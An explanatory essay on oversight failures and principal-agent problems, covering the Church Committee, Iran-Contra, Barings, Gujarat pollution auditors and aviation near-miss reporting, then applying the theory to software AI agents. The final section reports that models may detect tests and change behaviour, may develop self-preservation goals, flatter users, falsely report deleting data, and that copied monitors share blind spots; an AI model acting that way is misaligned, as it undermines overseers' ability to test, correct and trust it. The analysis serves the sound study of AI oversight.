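The committee established that American officials had started plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, though neither man died as a result. It found the system of command "so ambiguous" that it could not be certain at what level the plots had been authorised. The CIA might have acted without presidential approval, or a president might have given an order that the system had hidden. The committee thought the evidence allowed a reasonable inference that President Eisenhower had authorised the plot against Lumumba, but was too contradictory for a formal finding.

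The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* show that CIA leaders interpreted senior officials' demands to "get rid of" Castro differently. John McCone, who directed the agency from 1961, took such phrases to mean replacing the Cuban government. Richard Helms, who ran its covert operations under McCone, took them as permission to kill. Helms's predecessor, Richard Bissell, testified that he had told an earlier director about the assassination plot "circumlocutiously" and assumed that the director would tell the president in the same way. The message could have been lost at either step, and nobody could have checked.

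The officials also had a reason to stay silent at every stage. Helms doubted that the plot would succeed, and said he would have told McCone if he had thought otherwise. William Harvey, who ran the plot, thought it was too early to tell McCone in April 1962. By August he thought it was too late, because he had decided to end the plot. Superiors contributed to the silence by not asking questions. In 1961 Attorney General Robert Kennedy received information that the CIA was using gangsters in secret work against Castro, but the committee found no evidence that he asked what they were doing.

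The committee concluded that the presidents should have known about the plots even if nobody told them. Courts apply a related idea, wilful blindness, to people who deliberately avoid learning a fact. President Ford banned political assassination by executive order in February 1976, according to the National Security Archive. The order gave later officials an explicit policy in place of hints.

#### Poindexter and the Iran-Contra affair

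Ten years later, officials on the National Security Council's staff secretly used profits from arms sales to Iran to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Congress had restricted military aid to them. John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, told a congressional inquiry in July 1987 that he had approved this use of the money and had deliberately not asked the president. He wanted to protect Reagan from the decision and give him deniability if it leaked. He also testified that he had been sure Reagan would approve.

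Reagan said publicly that he had not known about the diversion of the money, and an independent prosecutor later found no credible evidence that he had. If both accounts are true, his adviser kept him ignorant without his arranging it. Reagan objected to this in a speech that August, saying that "no President should ever be protected from the truth." US law already required the president to approve the CIA's covert operations personally, by making a "finding", but that requirement could not help him control a decision that his adviser kept from him.

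#### Does deniability protect the state?

A serious argument for deniability is that a denial nobody fully believes can let a rival avoid retaliating without losing face. It may also protect the people who carried out the operation. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he was willing to believe that Eisenhower had not known about the flight. Eisenhower took responsibility, and a summit between the two sides collapsed within days.

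Deniability depends on what the government says in public, so a president can know about an operation and still deny it. Keeping him ignorant only spares him from lying, and it takes away his chance to refuse. American intelligence estimates had warned that Castro's successors might be worse than Castro, the kind of objection a president might have raised if anyone had asked him about killing Castro.

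Subordinates who decide on a president's behalf may also overrate their ability to guess his answer. If Poindexter had a 90% chance of guessing Reagan's answer correctly each time, and made ten such decisions without asking, there would be only a 35% chance that Reagan would have agreed with all of them. Even an adviser who knew Reagan very well would probably have approved something Reagan would have stopped.

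Deniability also weakens a leader's defence when he is telling the truth. If an organisation is known to keep its leader uninformed, people expect him to say "I did not know" whether or not it is true. The Church Committee could neither clear nor implicate the presidents, and an honest president would have been better off with a written record of what his staff had told him.

### When breaking a rule keeps people safe

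People who do dangerous work often have good reasons to depart from the handbook, because the people who wrote it could not foresee every situation. Suppose that operators must get out and check the guard at noon. At noon one of them is on a fast road with no verge, so he drives on to a lay-by and checks it at ten past. He has broken the rule, but an owner who punished him for it would be encouraging the next operator to stand in traffic. Much work depends on such adjustments, so unions can slow an employer down by telling members to follow every rule exactly.

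This is a good reason not to treat every departure as misconduct, but not a reason to leave departures unrecorded. The operator who waits for the lay-by does a little extra work to avoid a danger and would happily tell the manager, while the operator who leaves the drum running gets home earlier at someone else's risk and would rather the manager did not hear. But willingness to tell the manager is not a sufficient test. The helicopter crews in Iraq did not think they had anything to hide, yet their habits were dangerous because other people were relying on the written procedure.

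Under American aviation rules, a pilot in an emergency that needs immediate action may depart from any flight rule as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the regulator asks. This lets the pilot put safety first without disobeying the regulations, and lets the regulator find out whether the rule needs changing.

NASA's waivers could have worked in a similar way. A waiver puts a departure from a rule in writing and makes a named person responsible for it. But the Rogers Commission found that nothing at NASA required every level of management to consider the waivers, so Mulloy could lift his own constraint flight after flight. One remedy would be to let a manager waive a constraint twice, then require the level above to agree to any further waiver and either get the fault fixed or openly change the rule. The third of Mulloy's six waivers would then have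 needed Aldrich's signature, months before Challenger's last flight.

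## Independent channels: auditors, whistleblowers and near-miss reports

NASA had its own safety and quality staff before the Challenger accident, but the Rogers Commission found that they had little independence. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware that the quality staff were supposed to check. When staff in that position object to a decision, their objection goes to the person responsible for the work.

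### What makes a channel independent

Suppose the mowing contractor's chief executive wants a safety inspector to find out what happens at the depots. If the regional manager picks the inspector, sets her bonus and can dismiss her, she has an incentive to report that his depots are in order. Even if he has no power over her, she has to be able to turn up unannounced, measure the guards and talk to operators without their manager in the room. If she reads only the maintenance sheets that depot managers send her, she will just repeat what they say. Her findings also have to go to somebody who can overrule the regional manager, because he can ignore a report addressed to him.

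A client's power to dismiss its auditor matters even if the auditor is fairly honest. Suppose an outside auditor makes $10,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. If she reports a violation, there is a 60% chance that the client will replace her, so reporting costs her $30,000 on average. If she leaves the violation out, there is a 10% chance that somebody will find out and she will lose $100,000. That costs her $10,000 on average, so she does better by keeping quiet. If someone other than the client appoints her and pays her the same fee whatever she finds, she no longer loses income by reporting the violation, and reporting becomes cheaper than leaving it out.

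### Separation of duties and the three lines

Separation of duties means dividing a job so that nobody can both do something and control the record of it. A mower operator should not sign the inspection sheet for the guard on his own mower, and a clerk who orders spare parts should not approve the invoices. In a bank, the front office trades and the back office confirms the trades, pays for them and keeps the accounts, so a trader who wants to hide a loss needs help from the back office. The arrangement costs an extra salary or two, so small offices are the most likely to do without it.

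Many large organisations, especially banks, arrange their checks in "three lines". The first line is the managers of the work, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who set limits and monitor whether managers keep to them. The third line is internal auditors, who examine the work of the other two and report to the board, usually through a committee of directors who do not run the business. The Institute of Internal Auditors set out this model in a 2013 position paper and revised it in 2020.

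Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three-lines model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, blurred responsibility, and relied on risk, compliance and audit staff who lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. JPMorgan illustrates part of this criticism, since some of its risk staff worked inside the office whose trades they monitored.

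Adding lines can also make the people in each one less careful. A single inspector who knows that nobody will check after her might miss 10% of worn guards. Three inspectors who each rely on the other two and miss half will together miss 12.5% (0.5³), even if their mistakes are unrelated. The model is still useful as a list of jobs that somebody has to do, but it doesn't show whether anybody is doing them.

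### Barings and the audit of 1994

Barings was a British merchant bank more than 230 years old. Its Singapore subsidiary traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The subsidiary's general manager, Nick Leeson, was supposed to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which Barings regarded as almost riskless. Instead, he made large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds. He ran both the trading desk and the back office that processed its trades, so he could hide the losses in a secret account, numbered 88888.

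The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated the collapse of Barings, and the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, presented its report to Parliament on 18 July 1995. According to his statement in Hansard (1995), the hidden losses began almost as soon as Leeson arrived in 1992. They exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. Barings went into administration on 26 February 1995, and by the next day the losses had reached £827 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the inquiry, puts the total at £927 million, including the cost of closing all the positions. Barings' recorded capital was about £350 million.

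#### What the internal auditors found

Internal auditors examined the Singapore office between 19 July and 1 August 1994, and their report circulated among senior managers in London, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*. The auditors did not discover the fraud, but they recommended that Leeson give up his responsibility for the back office, which had made the fraud possible. Barings did not carry out the recommendation.

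The auditors had also weakened their own warning by including reasons a manager could use to do nothing. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* quotes their 24-page report, which described a "significant general risk" in letting Leeson both trade and settle the accounts. But they accepted that he would have to stay active in both offices because the back office lacked experienced staff, and they worried that a competitor might hire him away.

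The managers had plenty of reason to prefer that. At one point they believed Leeson's supposedly riskless trading brought in more than 60% of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after Barings had set aside another £102 million for bonuses. Accurate figures would have eliminated most of both the profit and the bonuses.

#### Later warnings

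Outsiders had further chances to catch Leeson after the internal audit. According to The Independent, the Singapore exchange's compliance head complained in a letter on 11 January 1995 that he could not get an adequate explanation for a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888 because Leeson was away. Margin is the deposit an exchange demands against possible losses. That month the external auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, found a discrepancy of 7.7 billion yen (about $82 million) in the accounts. Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson* recounts that they spent two weeks trying to get a satisfactory explanation from Leeson, who later pleaded guilty in Singapore to deceiving them. The auditors were independent in that Leeson could not dismiss them, but they still depended on him for information.

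London was also sending Singapore the money to cover the losses, without independently checking what it was for. Managers in London mostly believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients, against only about £31 million in collateral. Nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994. He nominally reported to several managers, and each could assume another was supervising him.

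According to The Independent, investigators in Singapore thought Barings could probably have avoided collapse if it had acted at any time before February 1995, when the losses were still about a quarter of the final figure. The investigators had the benefit of hindsight, while a manager in August 1994 could not have known that this office was different from the many small offices that let one person do too much without any fraud. But putting someone else in charge of the back office would have cost one salary, and the managers could have seen that this was worth paying without suspecting Leeson of anything.

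### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and send the results to the regulator. The court added safeguards. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, for example, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors, and a plant could buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements.

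Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed audit for two years. These plants had to accept an auditor drawn by lot, who received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

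Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
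|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Repeat readings used to check the auditor | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the drop came from the rules rather than from better auditors volunteering for the reformed system.

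#### Cleaner factories

Plants also polluted less when they expected honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attributed this to the regulator's enforcement, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

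The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. Part of the measured fall in pollution comes from a few very dirty plants that had kept the old audits, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment tested the lottery, the central fund, the fee and the repeat readings together, so it cannot show how well any of them would work alone. A higher fee without repeat readings would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could keep the money and invent the figures as before. If the scheme had run for more than two years, the college staff might have started taking bribes too.

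The Gujarat reform stopped plants from hiring and firing their auditors, so the auditors did not need unusual courage. This made them more like Olken's village auditors in Indonesia, who came from central government and did not depend on the villages.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Auditors are asked to look for problems. A whistleblower, usually an employee, reports wrongdoing they have come across, often to someone outside the reporting line. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who brings fraud to light. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the chain of events that exposed it. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive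 the press called the whistleblower.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media and regulators of particular industries 13% each, and auditors 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job includes policing such frauds, exposed only 7%, and shareholders 3%. Dyck and colleagues argued that employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their normal work, while the SEC has to search for it.

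These percentages are shares of the frauds that came to light, so they exclude frauds that nobody exposed. The same economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The percentages also don't show that an average employee is more likely to speak up than an average auditor. A company may have 50,000 employees and one audit firm, and when one employee reports a fraud, 99 others may have known about it and said nothing.

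#### Retaliation and rewards

Employees often have good reason to stay silent about fraud. In the study, 45% of employee whistleblowers did not give their names. Of those who did, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not, but journalists who exposed one tended to find better jobs.

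Rewards under American law are sometimes large enough to outweigh these costs. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and such claims are more likely to arise, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Those whose claims succeeded collected $46.7 million on average. The gap between industries remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences, though the comparison isn't an experiment. By contrast, they found no evidence that the new legal protection Congress gave employees in 2002, after Enron's collapse, had increased whistleblowing.

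A share of the money can also give an employee a reason to wait. He can expect at most $3 million for reporting a fraud that has cost the government $10 million, but up to $30 million if he waits until it has cost $100 million and nobody else reports it first. Most safety warnings also produce no money to share. An operator who reports a worn guard before it injures anyone has saved the contractor a lawsuit, but there is no recovery from which to pay him.

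### Reporting near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to their airline, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

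The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. But pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, which also takes reports from air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

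A pilot who has descended below his assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts may telephone him with questions. They then send back the part of the form that carries his name, stamped with the date, which he keeps as proof that he reported. They remove identifying details before the account enters a public database.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use a pilot's safety report against him unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence if he reported it within ten days, it was inadvertent, it involved no accident, crime or lack of competence, and the FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years. A pilot who deliberately flies under a bridge can therefore still be penalised if the FAA learns of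 it independently, even if he reported it. This answers the usual objection that immunity encourages recklessness, at least if the FAA can tell a deliberate violation from a mistake.

#### Why the counts are not accident rates

The system has collected well over a million reports, but NASA warns against using them to measure how dangerous flying is. As with the mowing crew's near misses, the count depends partly on people's willingness to report. Pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, so a change in enforcement can change the number of reports without any change in flying. NASA does not verify most accounts, and the database does not record how many flights passed without incident.

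The number of reports is roughly a minimum for the number of incidents, since 40 genuine reports of runway confusion at an airport mean that it happened at least 40 times. A single report can be enough to help prevent the next accident, and TWA's pilots needed only one from United's crew.

### When a warning reaches someone who cannot act

NASA can alert the FAA, an airline or an airport to a danger, but it has no authority to change an approach chart or close a runway. Pilots are willing to report to NASA because it has no power over them, but its lack of power also leaves it dependent on others to fix what they report. This works well enough in aviation because the FAA and the airlines have strong reasons to avoid a crash. At Barings, the internal auditors also had no power to take the back office away from Leeson, and the managers who did were earning bonuses from his profits.

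Channels can also pass on too many false alarms. Suppose the mowing contractor's hotline receives five calls a year about dangers that could kill someone and 500 about late wages, rude foremen and harmless rattles. A clerk who recognises four of the five serious calls, but mistakes a tenth of the others for serious ones, will send the chief executive 54 urgent messages, 50 of them false alarms. After reading the first dozen, the chief executive may conclude that the hotline is a place to complain about foremen. Asking each caller for a photograph or the mower's number would help her more than urging people to call less.

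Independence can also weaken over time. An inspector who has visited the same depot for six years has friends there, may hope to work there, and has approved its guards so often that finding a fault now means admitting she missed it earlier. Moving her to another region solves this, but her successor will lack her local knowledge, such as which roads have loose gravel.

### The case for the ordinary line

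For most warnings, the depot manager is still the right person to tell. An operator who reports a worn guard to him at eight o'clock can have a new one by nine, because the manager knows where the spare guards are and has the authority to keep the mower in the yard. A hotline clerk at head office would have to find out which mower the caller meant, whether its guard was worn and who could replace it, and would end up phoning the depot manager. If operators routinely bypass him, he will also learn less about his own machines.

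There is a similar argument against letting inspectors stop work whenever they choose. An inspector who stops every doubtful mower will never take the blame for an injury, and somebody else has to deal with the delay. The depot manager will sometimes judge badly, but he is responsible for both risks and has to weigh the danger of using the mower against the danger of leaving the roadside unmown, where drivers can't see round the bend.

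This argument depends on the manager being willing to act. It fails when he is the problem, as Leeson was, or when his superiors profit from leaving things as they are. The chief executive could therefore have operators report ordinary faults through the depot and keep the hotline for cases where the manager has refused to act or they are afraid to tell him. She could also let the inspector take a mower out of service for 24 hours. After that, it would return to work only if a named executive from outside the region inspected the evidence and signed for it. This would prevent the inspector from keeping the crews idle for long and the executive from later claiming that nobody had told him.

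## Which principal-agent results hold for software agents

An executive who approves a mower that may be unsafe has a reason to check its guard first, because she could lose her job if it injures someone. Suppose the contractor replaces its operators with a software agent that drives the mowers, reads their cameras and orders spare parts. The developer is the technology company that trained the agent's model, the deployer is the contractor, and the users are the depot managers who tell the agent what to mow. The agent has no job to lose and no reason to rush home, but it can still leave the drum running beside a walker.

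Economists developed principal-agent theory for people. The table compares some of its usual assumptions with both kinds of operator.

| Usual assumption | Human operator | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and penalties change what the agent does | Yes | No, but rewards during training do |
| The principal cannot see most actions | Yes | Logs can record them all, if somebody can read and interpret the logs |
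| The principal cannot test the agent thoroughly before hiring | A trial week at most | Thousands of tests, which may not match use |
| Agents make separate mistakes | Mostly | Copies share faults |
| The agent has one principal | Usually | Developer, deployer and user may all count |
| Instructions are incomplete | Yes | Yes |
| The principal can measure only some of the work | Yes | Yes, in training as well as in use |

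### Penalties and training rewards

A fine deters an operator because he wants to keep his money. Kolt (2026) argued in *Governing AI Agents* that software has no such preference by default, and that building one in could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with whoever it worked for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

Random inspections are much less effective when they don't deter violations. In the inspection game, an owner who committed to inspecting slightly more than 10% of jobs got full compliance, because the operator did not want to risk losing $9. Suppose instead that the software leaves the drum running on 2% of jobs, whatever the inspection rate. Inspecting a random 10% of 1,000 jobs would find about two of the 20 violations, and the contractor would have to inspect 90% to find about 18. Finding two may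 still be valuable if they reveal a fault that the developer can correct, but the inspections don't make other jobs safer until the developer does so.

The nearest counterpart to pay is the reward a model receives in training. The developer's software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Unlike a wage, this reward usually comes before the work starts, and the contractor does not set it. If the contractor finds ten violations in June, it can rewrite its instructions, remove some of the agent's permissions or stop using the agent. It can also complain to the developer, who may or may not change the next version.

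Kolt also thought that incentives often address the wrong problem, because many software failures come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. Software differs from human agents only in degree here. As Hendry argued, honest human agents misunderstand their instructions too, and a bonus would not help an operator with failing eyesight.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) were more optimistic about the theory in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They argued that systems in which one model hands out subtasks to others and combines the results have the private information and diverging goals that produce agency loss. As a remedy, they proposed mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce the result the designer wants.

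One illustration is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one in three to two in three. A $100 bonus for a rich find persuades the miner to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. This result depends on the miner wanting the $100.

Rauba and colleagues defended the assumption that language models are rational, arguing that it may suit models better than people because developers explicitly train models to optimise an objective. It does not follow that a trained model will respond to a new payment after training has ended. They defined a mechanism as having one rule that limits what can happen and another that assigns payments or penalties. The first kind of rule is easy to apply to software agents, since the contractor can fit a switch that cuts power to the drum near a school. The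 second has to work mainly through training, and they wrote that custom training rewards had not stopped models from developing goals of self-preservation.

### Complete logs and limited attention

The contractor can record every command the software sends to a mower, whereas it could never watch all its human operators. Kolt pointed out that software agents can produce detailed records automatically, and that developers can often read the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it acts. Principals can then observe much of what Arrow called hidden action.

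Somebody still has to read the records. If 50 mowers each produce 20,000 log entries a day, a manager who reads one entry every two seconds for eight hours gets through 14,400 of the million entries, or about 1.4%. A program can read them all, but it needs a rule for recognising the entries that matter.

Rauba and colleagues observed that monitoring stops being practical once checking the work takes longer than doing it. A model supervising other models has more time than a person, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of information in long texts. In response to the objection that better technology will let supervisors observe everything, Rauba and colleagues argued that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring took no time or effort. That goes too far, because an owner who could monitor her operators effortlessly would still not want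 to mow the verges herself. But a supervisor that rereads everything its subordinates have read is repeating a good part of their work.

#### Are monitoring contracts unworkable?

In *Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap*, Aradhyamath (2026) makes the stronger claim that the contracts principals use to monitor agents cannot work when the agent is a deep neural network. A principal can pay for more information about an ordinary agent, but on this view her lack of information about a neural network is structural, because she cannot see how it reaches its decisions.

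The principal cannot observe the reasoning of a software agent or a human operator. Holmström's principle requires only a signal that carries information about what the agent did, and a complete log is a better signal than most employers get. A contract can therefore require the drum to stop at fifty metres and use the log to check that it did, however opaque the model is.

Opacity matters more when the contractor has delegated a judgement, such as which of two overgrown bends to mow first. The log shows which bend the agent chose, but not whether it chose well. The manager could ask the agent to explain, but the explanation may be wrong. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, cite experiments in which features that a model never mentioned had influenced its answer. They also describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its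 memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the text of its current session. Nothing suggests that the agent was concealing anything, so removing motives to lie would not have corrected its false report.

Aradhyamath's second point is that principals rely on agents to object when an instruction is wrong. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can favour agreement with the user over accuracy. People then accept the output without really evaluating it, so a mistake in the instruction carries through into work that looks finished. Aradhyamath concluded that no meaningful way of correcting errors remains, and that principal-agent theory was never designed for an agent that is too compliant.

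But Prendergast's "yes men" were also too compliant, and the same precaution works for software. The manager can ask which bend is more dangerous before giving his own opinion. He can also ask again in a new session that contains no trace of what he said, which is impossible with a person. Some of his other sources of information, such as the drum log or a phone call from a cyclist, still don't depend on the agent's willingness to disagree.

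### Testing a model before using it

An owner who judged a human operator by accidents alone needed about 240 years without an accident to become 90% sure that the operator was careful. A contractor can test the software in 10,000 simulated encounters over a weekend. If the software fails to stop in one encounter out of 1,000 on average, a test of 3,000 encounters has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. Kolt noted that researchers can also run experiments on software agents that would be impossible with people.

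The tests have to be repeated because the same agent may behave differently each time. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading agents, which found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Accuracy had improved over the previous 18 months, but reliability had not kept up.

Even many repetitions may not predict what happens on the road, because the simulation may not include, for example, a person lying in long grass. Rauba and colleagues also point to evidence that models try to detect whether they are being tested and adjust their behaviour accordingly, as an operator might when he recognises the manager's van.

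If the agent recognises every test, a perfect score is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But if it fails to recognise even a small share of tests, enough testing can reveal misbehaviour. Suppose that it misbehaves in one encounter out of 100 when it believes it is not being tested, and that it fails to recognise one test in 20. Each test then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing the problem. A hundred tests would probably miss it, but 10,000 would have a 99% chance of finding it. Making tests harder to recognise may therefore help more than adding tests that are easy to recognise. Records from actual use can help check the results of both kinds of test.

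#### Who knows about the defects?

Rauba and colleagues suggested that the nearest thing to signing a contract with a model is releasing it to the public. On this view, a model that hides its goals before release is a case of hidden information, like a used car with a defect only the seller knows about, while one that misbehaves after release is a case of hidden action. They admitted that the distinction is less clear than in economics because nobody has defined the contract.

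Another difficulty is that the usual remedies for hidden information rely on someone who knows about the defect and cares about the consequences. An owner could offer human operators a choice between $200 a day and $180 a day plus $10,000 after a year without a violation. Over 220 working days, a careful operator earns more with the bonus and a careless one earns more without it, so the owner can tell them apart by which offer they choose. Software has no use for either sum, and it may not be able to identify its own defects. Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that models have only partial insight into what they know and often express high confidence in wrong answers.

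The used-car model fits the developer better, because the developer knows more about its product than the contractor does. The developer also has money and a reputation to lose, so penalties can still affect the people behind the software. If it agrees to pay for injuries the software causes, the contractor gains some evidence that the developer's tests went well. A refusal is less informative, since a cautious developer might refuse to insure even a good product.

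### When every operator has the same fault

Human operators have different weaknesses, so the contractor can expect their mistakes to be spread out, but every copy of a trained model may fail in the same situation. If each of 1,000 human operators has a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake on a given day, about ten will make one that day, and rarely more than 20. Suppose instead that the same software runs all 1,000 mowers and misreads the camera when the winter sun is low, which happens on one day in 100. The average is still ten failures a day, but all the mowers fail on the same afternoon. Until then every mower has a clean record, but all of that evidence comes from days without low sun.

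Shared faults also weaken comparisons between agents. If every human operator in the county has trouble with flying stones, the gravel is probably the cause, but if ten copies of the same software have that trouble, the cause could also be a fault in the software. The contractor would have to put a person or a different model on the same road to find out which it is.

Using copies to check each other has the same problem. Suppose a model searching camera pictures for walkers misses 10% of them. If three copies made independent mistakes, all three would miss the same walker only one time in 1,000. But suppose the model never recognises people sitting in long grass, who make up 6% of walkers, and misses the others at random. Then all three copies will miss the same walker slightly more than 6% of the time, because repetition removes nearly all of the random mistakes but none of the shared ones.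 Kolt described the use of software agents to monitor other agents as promising but potentially perilous, partly because the monitors are susceptible to the same risks. A different model may help if it doesn't share the blind spot.

Copies have one large advantage: the developer can correct a fault on every mower at once. But taking a faulty operator off the road becomes harder. A contractor that dismisses one careless person out of ten loses a tenth of its mowing, while withdrawing a faulty model stops all of it. Kolt warned that switching off agents may be costly where a lot depends on them. A manager who would lose a week's work has a reason to decide that the fault is minor.

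### Developers, deployers and users as principals

The standard model has one principal, but several parties influence what a software agent does. The developer may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, the contractor instructs it to stop for walkers, and a depot manager tells it to finish the route by three o'clock. Someone must decide beforehand whose instruction comes first if it cannot do all of this.

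Cheong and colleagues argued that this breaks the two-party relationship that agency law is based on, because users cannot see or change most of what controls the agent. They cite a 2026 study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If the mower's software orders spare guards from the developer's commercial partner, the contractor may never learn that it paid too much.

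Human agents can also have several principals, and Kolt pointed out that the law has rules for such cases. A trustee, for example, can have a duty to treat several beneficiaries impartially. A human agent can also consult all the principals when their wishes conflict. Kolt thought getting informed consent from every principal would be highly impractical for a popular system, which might have millions of them.

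In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguished an agent's principal from its owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. A vendor can therefore operate an agent while a customer has authority over its work. In the roadside mowing example, the contractor could withdraw the agent's permission to mow, but only the developer could stop the program. The contractor needs to know before the first job who can stop it on a weekend.

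Having several parties also makes it harder to assign blame. The same injury might result from careless testing by the developer, poor instructions from the contractor or an impatient depot manager. Cheong and colleagues observed that without internal logs and the developer's instructions, an outsider often cannot distinguish negligence from a deliberate compromise between two risks. If each party expects another to pay for the injury, none has much reason to prevent it. Leeson's managers similarly each assumed that another was supervising him, although they all worked for the same firm.

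### Agents that hire other agents

The mowing agent may start a second agent to buy spare parts, and the second may start a third to compare prices. Under the common law, as Kolt describes it, an agent can usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. A contractor could give its software the same rule, but would have to define "consent" and "emergency".

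Without a limit, the number of agents grows quickly. If the first agent starts three others, and each new one starts three more for two further rounds, the contractor has 39 agents it did not appoint. Stopping the first may not stop the rest. Ferreira noted that the party assigning a subtask may not be the ultimate principal, so an agent at the bottom could follow its immediate instructions exactly and still act against the contractor's wishes.

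Rauba and colleagues' comparison works best here, because a supervising agent sees what its subagents report but not necessarily everything they read. Even without a hidden goal, a subagent might find a cheap guard and a notice recalling it, then report only the price. The supervisor would then have the same problem as an executive who reads only a summary.

Managers in a human hierarchy tend to reword instructions as they pass them down, and some of the meaning is lost. Software can avoid this loss by attaching the contractor's original words to every subtask, with almost no extra computation. It can also record who started each agent. Neither measure ensures that a subagent interprets the words correctly, but an investigator can compare what it did with what the contractor asked for.

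### Incomplete instructions

None of the differences so far helps the contractor write better instructions. Suppose the contractor tells the agent to keep every verge below 15 centimetres at the lowest cost, but doesn't mention the flowers a family has left where their son died, because nobody thought of them. A human operator would probably mow round the flowers.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI alignment to incomplete contracting, a problem economists and lawyers had studied for decades. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation, and contracts between people usually are. A training reward is similarly incomplete when it differs from what the people concerned value. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), in its account of this argument, explains that the ideal would be a complete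 contingent contract, which covers every possibility. Nobody can write one that covers everything that might happen at a roadside.

People can work under incomplete contracts because they do not rely on the text alone. An operator who finds the flowers uses law, custom and what he knows about grief to work out what his employer would want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on how to build AI that can connect its instructions to this external structure as people do. The parallel is strong because it depends on the limits of the person writing the instructions, which are the same whether a person or an AI reads them.

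Kolt added that an agent could learn to be uncertain about its principal's goals and ask when they are unclear. Answering takes up some of the time the principal saved by delegating. The contractor will probably be glad if an agent asks about one unusual object a day, but if it asks about every dandelion, somebody will soon tell it to stop.

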